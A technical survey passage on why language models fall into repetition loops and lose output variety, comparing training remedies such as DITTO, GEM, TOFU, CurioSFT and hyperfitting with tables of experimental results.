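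Xu and colleagues aimed their method, DITTO, at self-reinforcement. They take a sentence from the training text, repeat it until it fills the model's context, and add this loss for each token in the second and later copies:

−log(1 − |p_n − λp_(n−1)|).

Here p_n is the token's probability in copy n, and p_(n−1) is its probability in the previous copy. With λ at 0.5, the loss is lowest when the probability halves with each copy, for example from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15. Training used these artificial texts and ordinary text in equal parts. The table compares the methods on Wikipedia text under greedy decoding.

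| Training | Repeated four-word runs | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 5.2% | 25.8 | 0.74 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |

Unlikelihood training with both losses produced far less repetition than DITTO, but its continuations were often irrelevant to the opening, and raters preferred DITTO's text 65% of the time. DITTO also lowered perplexity, though 10,000 extra updates, half of them on ordinary text, may have contributed.

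When Xu and colleagues fed the models repeated sentences, the probabilities still rose from copy to copy after unlikelihood training and ScaleGrad, but fell after DITTO. Unlikelihood training and ScaleGrad reduced repetition, probably by making the model less likely to enter a loop, but they did not stop its confidence from growing inside one. DITTO lowers confidence in the unusual case of repeated text and does not train the model to be less confident elsewhere.

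Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, start from the order in which models learn. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch for 100 passes over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Early in training, its top prediction was a token from the preceding text about 90% of the time. This share fell as training went on, and kept falling after the validation loss had started to rise. Repetition was thus worst in the undertrained model, whereas over-confidence from memorising the data should have grown with further training. (The overfitted model's text fitted its openings badly, however.)

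Their remedy, self-contrastive training, uses an early version of the model as a bad example. Where the correct token is new but the early version predicts a repeat, they multiply the early version's logits by 4 and add them to the model's during training. If the early version's logit for the repeated token is 1 higher than for the correct one, the model's own logit for the correct token must be more than 4 higher than for the repeated one for the sum to rank the correct token first. After training, the model generates text without the early version.

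With greedy decoding on Wikipedia text, the share of tokens that had appeared in the previous 16 fell from 41% to 23%, close to the 17% in human text and lower than ScaleGrad's 30%. The share that had appeared in the previous 128 tokens was still 62%, compared with 46% in human text. Guan and Huang say the model can still fall into loops.

### Repetition in the training text

These methods all reduce repetition, though they assume different causes. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common explanation, that models repeat because their training text contains repetition and that the methods work because they stop models from learning it.

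They first sorted the texts in each of five collections by how many of their two-word sequences were repeats. They then divided each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. In every collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. The models' greedy output contained more than ten times as much repetition as their training text.

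Repetitive texts may also differ from others in subject and style, so Li and colleagues ran another experiment on complete text collections. Their method, repetition dropout, hides a random 60% of the repeated n-grams from the attention mechanism during training, so the model can't use them to predict later words. As a control, they hid the same number of tokens chosen at random. The table shows the share of repeated four-word runs in text generated by greedy decoding, with perplexity in brackets.

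| Training text | Usual training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.6% (22.0) | 22.7% (23.5) | 2.1% (28.3) |
| US court documents | 42.2% (16.1) | 27.8% (18.9) | 3.5% (20.7) |
| Web pages | 67.9% (80.4) | 52.3% (91.8) | 11.1% (107.0) |

All these models were trained with the cross-entropy loss, so the loss alone does not make loops inevitable. Perplexity rose because people repeat themselves, and a model that can't learn from earlier uses of a word predicts the next use less well. Li and colleagues examined 300 cases of repetition in human text and found that about half served a grammatical purpose and a quarter concerned the topic. When they hid the earlier uses of a topic word from an ordinary GPT-2, the model gave the word a noticeably lower probability. Some of the high probability that models give to repeated words is therefore justified.

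Guan and Huang provide even clearer evidence that the training text matters. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on three versions of Wikipedia, each with 20,000 examples, and counted how many texts generated with greedy decoding ended in a loop.

| Training text | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Original passages | 60% |
| 30 random sentences per example | 96% |
| 30 random sentences, with almost no shared words between neighbours | 1.7% |

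Both versions with random sentences are incoherent. They differ mainly in whether nearby sentences share words, which was enough to change the loop rate from 96% to 1.7% with the same loss and decoding method.

It is less certain that earlier methods succeed only because they penalise repetition. Li and colleagues tested this by restricting the methods to repeated words. ScaleGrad, which normally treats all earlier words as old, lowered repeated four-word runs from 32.6% to 4.4%. The figure was 6.9% when they applied it only to repeated words, which make up 19% of the text, and 10.9% when they applied it to a random selection of the same size. Choosing repeated words helped, but the random selection still achieved about three quarters of the full reduction.

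Another method merges certain frequent word pairs into single tokens, on the theory that loops come from words that many other words lead to. The evidence fits their explanation better. Merging only the repeated pairs worked as well as merging all the chosen pairs (27.1% against 28.4%), and merging the same number of random pairs made repetition worse (37.6%).

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, 38.5% of the four-word runs in the text it generated by greedy decoding were repeats. The share fell to 8.9% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, but only to 36.8% after training on more repetitive instruction data made from Wikipedia. The two datasets differ in much more than repetition, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the dropout experiment. Size alone did not solve the problem.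 In the OPT family of models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off.

If a model's repetition comes from its training text, over-confidence is not needed to explain it. A model that has correctly learned that words tend to recur will give recent words a high probability, and greedy decoding will exaggerate the pattern, as in the earlier example of A and B. The model may still overestimate how often people repeat themselves, particularly when it is continuing its own output.

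### Training on examples of failure

Recent work on large models tends to use their own bad output as training material. *FOCUS & RePAIR* applies two such methods to pruned models, to make them less likely to start repeating themselves and more likely to stop if they do.

FOCUS changes distillation, in which the pruned model learns to match the original model's whole distribution. If q is the original's probability for a token, FOCUS multiplies that token's contribution to the loss by

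q^β + (1 − q)^γ,

where β and γ are settings. The purpose is to stress tokens about which the original is confident, so that the pruned model doesn't spread probability over tokens the original considers unlikely.

RePAIR uses pairs of continuations, one by the pruned model that falls into a loop and one by the original model that starts just before the loop began. It penalises the pruned model unless its average log-probability per token is higher for the original model's continuation than for the looping one by a set margin.

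The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of its width removed. The model continued Wikipedia passages using top-p sampling with p = 0.9. A text counts as repetitive if one repeated phrase covers more than 30% of it.

| Training after pruning | Repetitive texts | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3% | 0.61 | 21.7 |
| With unlikelihood | 5.4% | 0.61 | 21.7 |
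| With ScaleGrad | 7.8% | 0.66 | 21.7 |
| With DITTO | 5.3% | 0.63 | 22.1 |
| With RePAIR | 2.2% | 0.68 | 22.1 |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 0.64 | 22.3 |
| FOCUS with DITTO | 0.5% | 0.72 | 22.9 |
| FOCUS with RePAIR | 0.6% | 0.73 | 23.1 |

FOCUS has no term for repetition and puts extra weight on confident predictions, yet it removed three quarters of the repetitive texts. It also raised the number of plausible candidates among the most probable tokens from about 149 to 202, and these candidates agreed better with the original model's, so it did more than make the model sharper. The improvement seems to have come from having the right alternatives available. A language model that judged the texts chose FOCUS and ordinary distillation equally often, 40.1% of the time each.

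Similar training can reduce stock phrases. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) identified phrases that language models overuse, some of which they write more than 1,000 times as often as people do. Wherever a model began such a phrase, the training raised the logits of suitable alternatives relative to the unwanted token. This removed about 90% of the overused phrases without lowering scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Such heavy overuse suggests that the models give these phrases too much probability, though they could still be well calibrated on most other text.

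Loops are also a problem in transcription, where there is usually only one correct next token and a good model should be confident. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained five models to transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. After supervised fine-tuning, it used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the model. Wherever possible, the worse answer was a transcription that looped. The table shows the share of 496 test pages on which each model looped until it reached the length limit.

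| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 16.1% | 4.0% |

Preference training reduced looping in all five models. Some of the reductions involve very few pages (from 8 to 1 for Nanonets), but Gemma's fall from 80 to 20 is too large to be chance. Many of the preference pairs also trained the models to prefer complete and accurate transcriptions, so the penalty on loops may not explain the whole reduction. Supervised fine-tuning reduced looping in four models but raised it from 3 pages to 16 in the smaller Qwen model.

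## Fine-tuning experiments on large language models: raising or lowering entropy

Supervised fine-tuning can easily make a model over-confident. Developers usually supply one example answer per prompt and train on the examples several times with the cross-entropy loss. This raises the probability of the example answer, and nothing offsets the effect because other good answers are missing from the data. This is why the old argument about over-confidence returned with large language models.

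Jiang and de Rijke worried about replies that would fit any message, whereas the recent work is mostly about models that give nearly the same answer every time a user repeats a question. Developers care about this partly because reinforcement learning often follows fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. If all the answers are alike, the model can't learn anything from the scores.

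### GEM: moving less probability

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, find two faults in the usual loss. First, it lowers the probability of every token except the one in the example, so a model trained on "I like coffee" learns to give less probability to "tea". Second, it keeps pushing up the probability of the example token until that token has all of it. They consider this less of a problem in pretraining, where the data are vast.

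Their first idea was to take probability only from the model's top-ranked token and to stop once the example token ranks first, when greedy decoding would already reproduce the example. Their actual method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), is a smoother version that calculates the pushes on the logits from a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, in which each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/β). They set β to 0.7, which sharpens the distribution as much as a temperature of 0.7 would.

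The table shows the pushes in the toy example when the correct next token is "your".

| Token | Probability | Push under the usual loss | Push under GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "your" (correct) | 0.15 | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| "all" | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.51 |
| "the" | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| "that" | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

GEM pushes the leading token down more and the improbable one less. Its upward push on the correct token also weakens sooner. If the correct token already has a probability of 0.9 and the other three have 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the upward push is 0.03 instead of 0.10.

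*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proved that GEM is equivalent to sharpening the model's predictions with a temperature of β and then applying the usual loss. After training, the model generates text without the sharpening, so its distributions are flatter than those in the data. If people continue "So long and thanks for" with the toy frequencies, the best GEM model gives the four words probabilities of about 0.39, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.12. Like the confidence penalty, GEM would make a calibrated model under-confident.

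However, if the data contain only one continuation, the best GEM model still gives it a probability of 1. GEM slows the collapse but does not rule it out, and it helps because fine-tuning stops long before the model reaches that point.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three passes over UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with answers by other language models. The average entropy was 0.42 with the usual loss and 0.76 with GEM. Two common protections against overfitting, weight decay and random noise in the embeddings, left it at 0.41 and 0.43. With GEM, at least one of 100 sampled programs was correct for 82.5% of a set of Python problems, up from 75.5% with the usual loss. The quality of single answers barely changed (32.7% against 32.6% on the Python problems). GEM also caused less forgetting, with average scores on six general tests falling by 0.3 points, against 1.5 with the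 usual loss.

### How much variety fine-tuning removes

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested whether fine-tuning reduces variety in general. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca and had each model answer the same prompts several times. They measured the overlap between the answers with Self-BLEU, where a lower score means more variety, and another language model rated the answers' quality from 0 to 5. The table gives the results for OLMo-2-13B, which had only been pretrained before this.

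| Training | Short stories, Self-BLEU | Quality | Short instructions, Self-BLEU | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Usual loss | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Fine-tuning with the usual loss raised quality and reduced variety in all six models, except that Qwen3-8B wrote slightly more varied stories afterwards, probably because its earlier training had made it reason at length instead of telling a story. Poor text can score well on Self-BLEU, the measure of variety. λ-PR (last row), an earlier loss that trades quality for variety, has by far the best Self-BLEU and the worst answers. Some of the original model's variety must also have come from poor text.

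Klypa and Cherednichenko name two causes. "Ignorance" means the model learns the dominant patterns in the fine-tuning data and neglects the rare ones. "Forgetting" means it loses alternatives it had learned in pretraining. They use GEM against forgetting and the focal loss, which comes from image recognition, against ignorance. The focal loss multiplies a token's usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct token, so tokens the model already predicts well add little to the total loss.

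Their own loss, TOFU (for "tempered focal"), combines the two. It multiplies each GEM update by

(1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p.

With γ at 2, this weight is 0.03 for a correct token with probability 0.9, 0.60 for probability 0.5, 1.22 for probability 0.1 and 1.07 for probability 0.01. MixCE instead gives the most weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

The better results with GEM and the focal loss fit the two proposed causes but do not establish them. Both losses give less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently, so they would leave its distributions flatter whatever had reduced variety.

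In mathematics, TOFU's variety came with lower average accuracy. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B found at least one correct answer to 88.0% of the GSM8K problems with TOFU and to 81.7% with the usual loss. But the average share of correct answers was 46.8% with TOFU and 60.1% with the usual loss. On two other mathematics tests, TOFU also raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer, and average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

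### Whether the loss is to blame

Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that standard fine-tuning inherently reduces diversity. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) disagree in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They compare the fine-tuned model with the people it should imitate, whereas Klypa and Cherednichenko compare theirs with the same model before fine-tuning.

The measure of variety here is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For a single token, it is the sum of the squared probabilities. The calibrated toy model has a collision probability of 0.33, and the over-confident one, with probabilities of 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, has 0.45. The collision ratio is the model's value divided by the human one, which the calibrated model matches, so the over-confident model's ratio is 1.36. A ratio above 1 means too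 little variety, and one below 1 means too much.

A small dataset can produce too little variety even if training has no bias towards any answer. Suppose people choose A and B equally often, but by chance half of all training runs give A a probability of 0.7 and the other half give it 0.3. The average over the runs is right, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50. A model that starts with very flat distributions and sees little data may instead stay too varied.

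Both errors must shrink with enough data. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which approaches zero as the model's expected loss approaches its minimum. In the toy example, this upper bound is about 0.33 and the actual difference is 0.12.

One study fine-tuned four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age and country, then asked one survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started near 1, but training on a small number of answers raised its ratio to 2.2 on one survey. After training on more than about 3,000 answers, every model had a median ratio within 10% of 1 on every survey.

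They also fine-tuned the same models on human-written solutions to coding problems. Two models had started out too varied and two too uniform, and all four moved towards the human level.

All these experiments used the ordinary cross-entropy loss. But the survey data contained many people's answers to each question, which most instruction datasets lack, and the models only had to choose from a list of options. The result shows that the loss can preserve variety when the data contain it, and it doesn't contradict the narrowing that Klypa and Cherednichenko measured on Alpaca.

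### Raising entropy only where there is a choice

The simplest remedy is to reward entropy at every token, as the confidence penalty does. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A small bonus hardly changed the entropy. A large one pushed some distributions towards uniformity and made training unstable. An intermediate bonus raised entropy but did not improve Pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct.

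Wang and colleagues argue that the bonus adds entropy in the wrong places. A name or number in a written solution often has only one correct value, whereas a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marks a point where the reasoning could go several ways. Applying the bonus only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave an average score of 52.3% on three tests outside mathematics, compared with 50.4% for the bonus on every token and 51.3% for the usual loss.

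The CurioSFT method uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher's distribution has a higher temperature than the model's, and an extra loss pulls the model's probability for each example token towards the teacher's. At the higher temperature, the most plausible alternatives are still more probable than nonsense.

The method chooses the temperature separately for each token. If the teacher's entropy at that point is H, the intended increase is

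0.5 / (1 + e^(−2(H − 1.2))).

This is 0.06 when H is 0.2, 0.25 when H is 1.2 and 0.49 when H is 3. A program then searches between 1.1 and 1.5 for the temperature that brings the entropy closest to the intended value.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, before and after reinforcement learning. PSFT limits how much fine-tuning can change the model, and DFT reweights each token's update according to the probability the model assigns to it.

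| Fine-tuning method | Entropy | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.36 | 48.1% | – |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

CurioSFT gave the best results, but higher entropy did not reliably mean higher accuracy. PSFT barely raised entropy and was still more accurate than GEM, whose entropy was twice as high. Using a temperature of 1.3 for every token gave slightly more entropy than the full CurioSFT method (0.45) but lower accuracy, at 49.8%. The base model's entropy was only 0.15, so by this measure fine-tuning with the usual loss raised entropy, even though Wang and colleagues report that entropy fell rapidly during fine-tuning.

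SED-SFT, which Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, published in the same month, selects its tokens with a simpler rule. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of the model's two most probable tokens. If the total is below a threshold, the position probably has several reasonable continuations, and the training adds the term

(p − 1/2)²

to the usual loss, where p is the probability of the correct token. The best setting applied this to about 30% of positions. With an invented threshold of 0.8, the term would apply after "So long and thanks for", where the top two words total 0.77, but not after "The capital of France is", where "Paris" alone has 0.92.

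At the weight Chen and colleagues used, the term slows the rise of confident predictions but does not reverse it. The term is smallest when p is 0.5, so on its own it would pull those predictions back towards 0.5. But the combined upward push on the correct token's logit is (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is never negative. When p is 0.9, the push is about 0.03, compared with 0.10 without the term, much the same as in the GEM example.

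The table gives Chen and colleagues' average accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

| Fine-tuning method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 43.3% | 56.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| GEM | 40.9% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| DFT | 54.2% | 55.4% | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| SED-SFT, all positions | 42.2% | 56.6% | 21.5% | 35.1% |
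| SED-SFT | 42.3% | 57.2% | 22.0% | 37.7% |

After fine-tuning, SED-SFT was no more accurate than the usual loss, but reinforcement learning then improved it more. It also produced the most varied answers of the four methods tested on this measure, with a Self-BLEU of 35.6 on contest problems, against 43.1 for the usual loss and 51.3 for DFT. However, the advantage in accuracy depends heavily on the setting. For Llama, it was 2.1 points at the best setting, almost nothing when the term applied to 20% or 50% of positions, and negative at 80%.

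DFT produced the least varied answers and the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, but it gained little from reinforcement learning on Qwen and finished last on both models. Wang and colleagues found no such disadvantage for DFT. They also found that GEM did better than the usual loss, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it did worse. The ranking of these methods depends on the model and the data.

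A related method preserves a model's confident predictions rather than flattening the distribution where it is uncertain. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) describes "confident conflicts", in which a small model gives high probability to one token but is trained to imitate a teacher that chose another. Many of these conflicts involve spaces, line breaks and mathematical notation, where copying the teacher teaches nothing useful about the problem. The method generates training examples from a mixture of the two models, weighted towards the teacher only where the small model is uncertain.

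### Lowering entropy on purpose

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, recommend the opposite. For each token, they add λ times the model's entropy to the usual loss, so training makes the distributions sharper. They intend this for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where many answers may be correct, the training data show only one, and a program called a verifier checks the result.

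Li and colleagues object that the usual loss leaves too little probability for other answers, while Dhanakshirur and colleagues object that the loss is the same whether that remaining probability goes to other correct answers or to wrong ones.

They illustrate this with an example in which every prompt has three possible answers. A and B are correct, and C is wrong. The expert who writes the training examples picks A or B at random. One candidate model matches the expert's distribution, giving A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of 0. For each prompt, every other candidate gives one correct answer a probability of 5/8, the other correct answer 1/8 and C 1/4.

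If no prompt occurs twice in the training data, one of these candidates has favourites that match all the expert's choices. Its loss is −log(5/8), or 0.47 per example, while the expert's own distribution has a loss of −log(1/2), or 0.69. Minimising the usual loss therefore selects a model that is wrong a quarter of the time over one that is never wrong. More examples don't help as long as the prompts are all different.

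An entropy penalty can reverse the choice. The entropy is 0.69 for the expert's distribution and 0.90 for the memorising model's. With λ at 2, the totals are 2.08 and 2.27, so training selects the expert's distribution, as it does for any λ above about 1.08.

The memorising model's probabilities are too spread out, but it is also over-confident. On new prompts, its most probable choice matches the expert's only half the time, although the model gives that choice a probability of 5/8.

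The example depends on an unusual set of candidates. If a model could give the expert's choice a probability of 1, it would have an even lower training loss and would never answer C. The paper's general theorem also relies on a penalty that gets stronger as the data grow and increasingly depends on how many answers are possible, whatever their probabilities. The experiments use ordinary entropy and a fixed λ, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will work.

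Dhanakshirur and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 for three passes over 300 to 1,000 examples. The table compares the best penalty with the usual loss, under both greedy decoding and sampling at a temperature of 0.8. MBPP contains introductory Python problems, and MATH contains competition mathematics problems.

| Test and model size | Greedy, usual loss | Greedy, entropy penalty | Sampled, usual loss | Sampled, entropy penalty |
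|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 58.2% | 38.3% | 57.3% |
| MBPP, 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| MATH, 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% | 37.0% | 46.8% |

Every penalty tested improved greedy accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy was still rising at the largest λ, 8. On MBPP, it peaked at a λ of 1 and had fallen back to 53.8% at 6. The table probably overstates the benefit somewhat because it gives the best of several settings on each test. The MBPP and MATH figures also come from only 200 problems each.

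The gains under sampling are about twice as large as the greedy gains, but the paper acknowledges that some of the difference may be the effect of a lower temperature. A lower temperature can't explain the greedy gains, so the penalty must have changed which tokens rank first. The argument about wasted probability doesn't explain that change. Most of the gain disappeared when the training examples contained only final answers, without the reasoning. This fits the idea that the penalty helps where there are several routes to a correct answer.

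### When the two prescriptions conflict

Lowering entropy can improve a model's accuracy on a single attempt, while raising it can improve the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose a test has two problems. A low-entropy model always solves the first and never solves the second, and a higher-entropy model solves each one 40% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the low-entropy model averages 50% and the higher-entropy model 40%. With ten attempts per problem, the low-entropy model still solves only the first, while the higher-entropy model has a 99% chance of solving each one at least once.

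A developer should therefore prefer the sharp model when a single attempt has to pass a check, and the varied model when they can check many attempts. TOFU's results on GSM8K show this trade-off, since coverage rose while average accuracy fell. Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested only single answers, so their results don't show whether their penalty would help when a program picks the best of many.

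There is no verifier for stories or opinions, and giving every user the same answer can be a failure even if the answer is good. A penalty that leaves the model with only one acceptable story would therefore be counterproductive.

The prescriptions to raise and to lower entropy conflict only where several continuations are good. There, an entropy penalty removes the spread of probability that SED-SFT and CurioSFT try to keep. Elsewhere, putting probability on an absurd token helps neither goal, and a number in a calculation may have only one correct value. The overfitted models of Carlsson and colleagues also show that sharper models don't necessarily write worse.

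### Variety lost at each stage of training

Chat models usually go through preference training after supervised fine-tuning, so their sameness may not come from the fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the contribution of each stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after every stage. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions, generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. For the reasoning models, they compared only the final answers.

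Think learns from reasoning examples, and Instruct learns to answer directly. RL-Zero goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much variety changes at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
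| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning thus accounts for nearly all of Think's loss of variety but little more than half of Instruct's. Preference optimisation used the same method in both models but removed much more variety from Instruct, probably because Think had little left.

The drop in variety during fine-tuning doesn't show that the cross-entropy loss made the models over-confident. Think's examples came from only two teacher models, so even a perfectly calibrated student would have lost variety. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used the same kind of loss, but with examples from more sources. Variety rose from 38% to 62% of the original level. Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute much of the difference to the training data, although retraining a narrowed model may also have had some effect.

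Most of the change was in meaning rather than wording. In stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the pretrained model and Think, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, about 60% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one of the programming tests. The loss of variety still made repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think already answered 93% of the questions correctly.

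Preference training can also reduce variety for a reason unrelated to predicting tokens. It rewards answers that people prefer and penalizes moving away from the fine-tuned model. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that without the penalty, a model could do best by putting all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. With the penalty, the outcome depends on the penalty's strength, β.

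*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the usual settings greatly over-represent the majority. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives two answers equal probability, and 60% of people prefer the first. In the standard model of preferences, the best solution raises the 60-to-40 odds of preference to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the first answer 98% of the time. Typical values of β range from 0.01 to 0.1, and lower values skew the odds further.

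More preference data would not correct this, because the best possible solution is itself lopsided, unlike the best possible solution in supervised fine-tuning.

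## Experiments on overfitted models that are sharp but do not repeat

Carlsson and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on a small set of short texts until the models had almost memorised them, a procedure they call hyperfitting. The models' predictions became extremely sharp and fitted new human text much worse, yet their greedy output became more varied and readers liked it better. This is the opposite of what we would expect if over-confidence made text repetitive.

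### The procedure and the human study

The models trained for 20 epochs on 2,000 random passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, with the usual cross-entropy loss and a very small learning rate. By the end, the training loss was close to zero, but the loss on held-out text had never improved.

For the human study, Carlsson and colleagues had each model continue 300 openings of 32 tokens, taken from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, for another 224 tokens. Three freelancers compared each continuation with the original text and chose the better one or called them equally good. The table shows how often they found the model's text at least as good as the original, and the type-token ratio of the last 96 tokens of greedy text. Human text had a ratio of 0.74.

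| Model | Greedy, before | Top-p, before | Greedy, hyperfitted | Type-token ratio, before | Type-token ratio, hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 34.4% | – | 52.4% | 0.51 | 0.62 |

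The scores count ties in the model's favor, so a model that writes as well as people would score above 50%. If raters called a fifth of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly, the score would be 60%.

Hyperfitting clearly improved greedy decoding. Judges liked the hyperfitted TinyLlama's greedy text about as much as that of the unmodified Llama with more than 60 times as many parameters. The advantage over sampling is less certain. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama it was 4.4 points, which could be chance given about 900 judgements of each method. With continuations of only 96 tokens, there was no advantage (50.1% against 50.5%). The top-p sampling baseline also used a temperature of 0.7, which produced more loops than a temperature of 1 in the GPT-2 experiments, so a higher temperature might have narrowed the gap.

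### Sharper and more over-confident

On the human texts from the study, the average entropy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 3.47 to 1.46. The average probability of its top-ranked token rose from 48% to 74%, and its perplexity rose from 13.1 to 103.

One of the texts mentions press coverage of Manchester City. After "Manchester", the original model gave "United" a probability of 42% and "City" 21%, while the hyperfitted model gave them 93% and 2%. Neither "Manchester" nor "United" occurs in the fiction the hyperfitted model had memorised, so its sharp predictions had carried over to unrelated text.

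These figures show that the hyperfitted model is over-confident as well as sharp. A calibrated model's log loss equals its entropy on average, but the hyperfitted model's perplexity of 103 corresponds to a log loss of 4.6, more than three times its entropy. The original model showed no comparable excess. Hyperfitting therefore produces an extreme form of the over-confidence that Jiang and de Rijke blamed for dull replies, yet it makes the text less repetitive.

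### Copying and chance

Carlsson and colleagues found that the models rarely recited the 2,000 passages they had memorised. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training set, although a few contained runs of nearly 40. They then added a "citation blocker", which stopped the model from continuing a training passage once it had reproduced five tokens in a row. The ratings hardly changed, falling from 42.9% to 41.2% for Llama and rising from 34.3% to 35.0% for TinyLlama. The models also did not write much the same thing after every opening. The overlap between continuations of different openings was about the same as before for Llama and lower for the other two models tested.

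When Carlsson and colleagues hyperfitted Llama on news instead of fiction, raters found its text at least as good as the original 66% of the time, compared with 51% when it was trained on Wikipedia. The news-trained model did best on all three kinds of opening, including fiction, so the subject of the training texts did not determine where the model improved. With the number of updates held constant, just 16 training passages were enough to keep TinyLlama's type-token ratio above 0.5, but eight were not.

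Swapping the positions of two of the 2,000 training passages produced a model whose top-ranked token differed from the original model's about 30% of the time. Many of a hyperfitted model's confident choices therefore depend on chance details of training, which is another sign that the confidence is unjustified.

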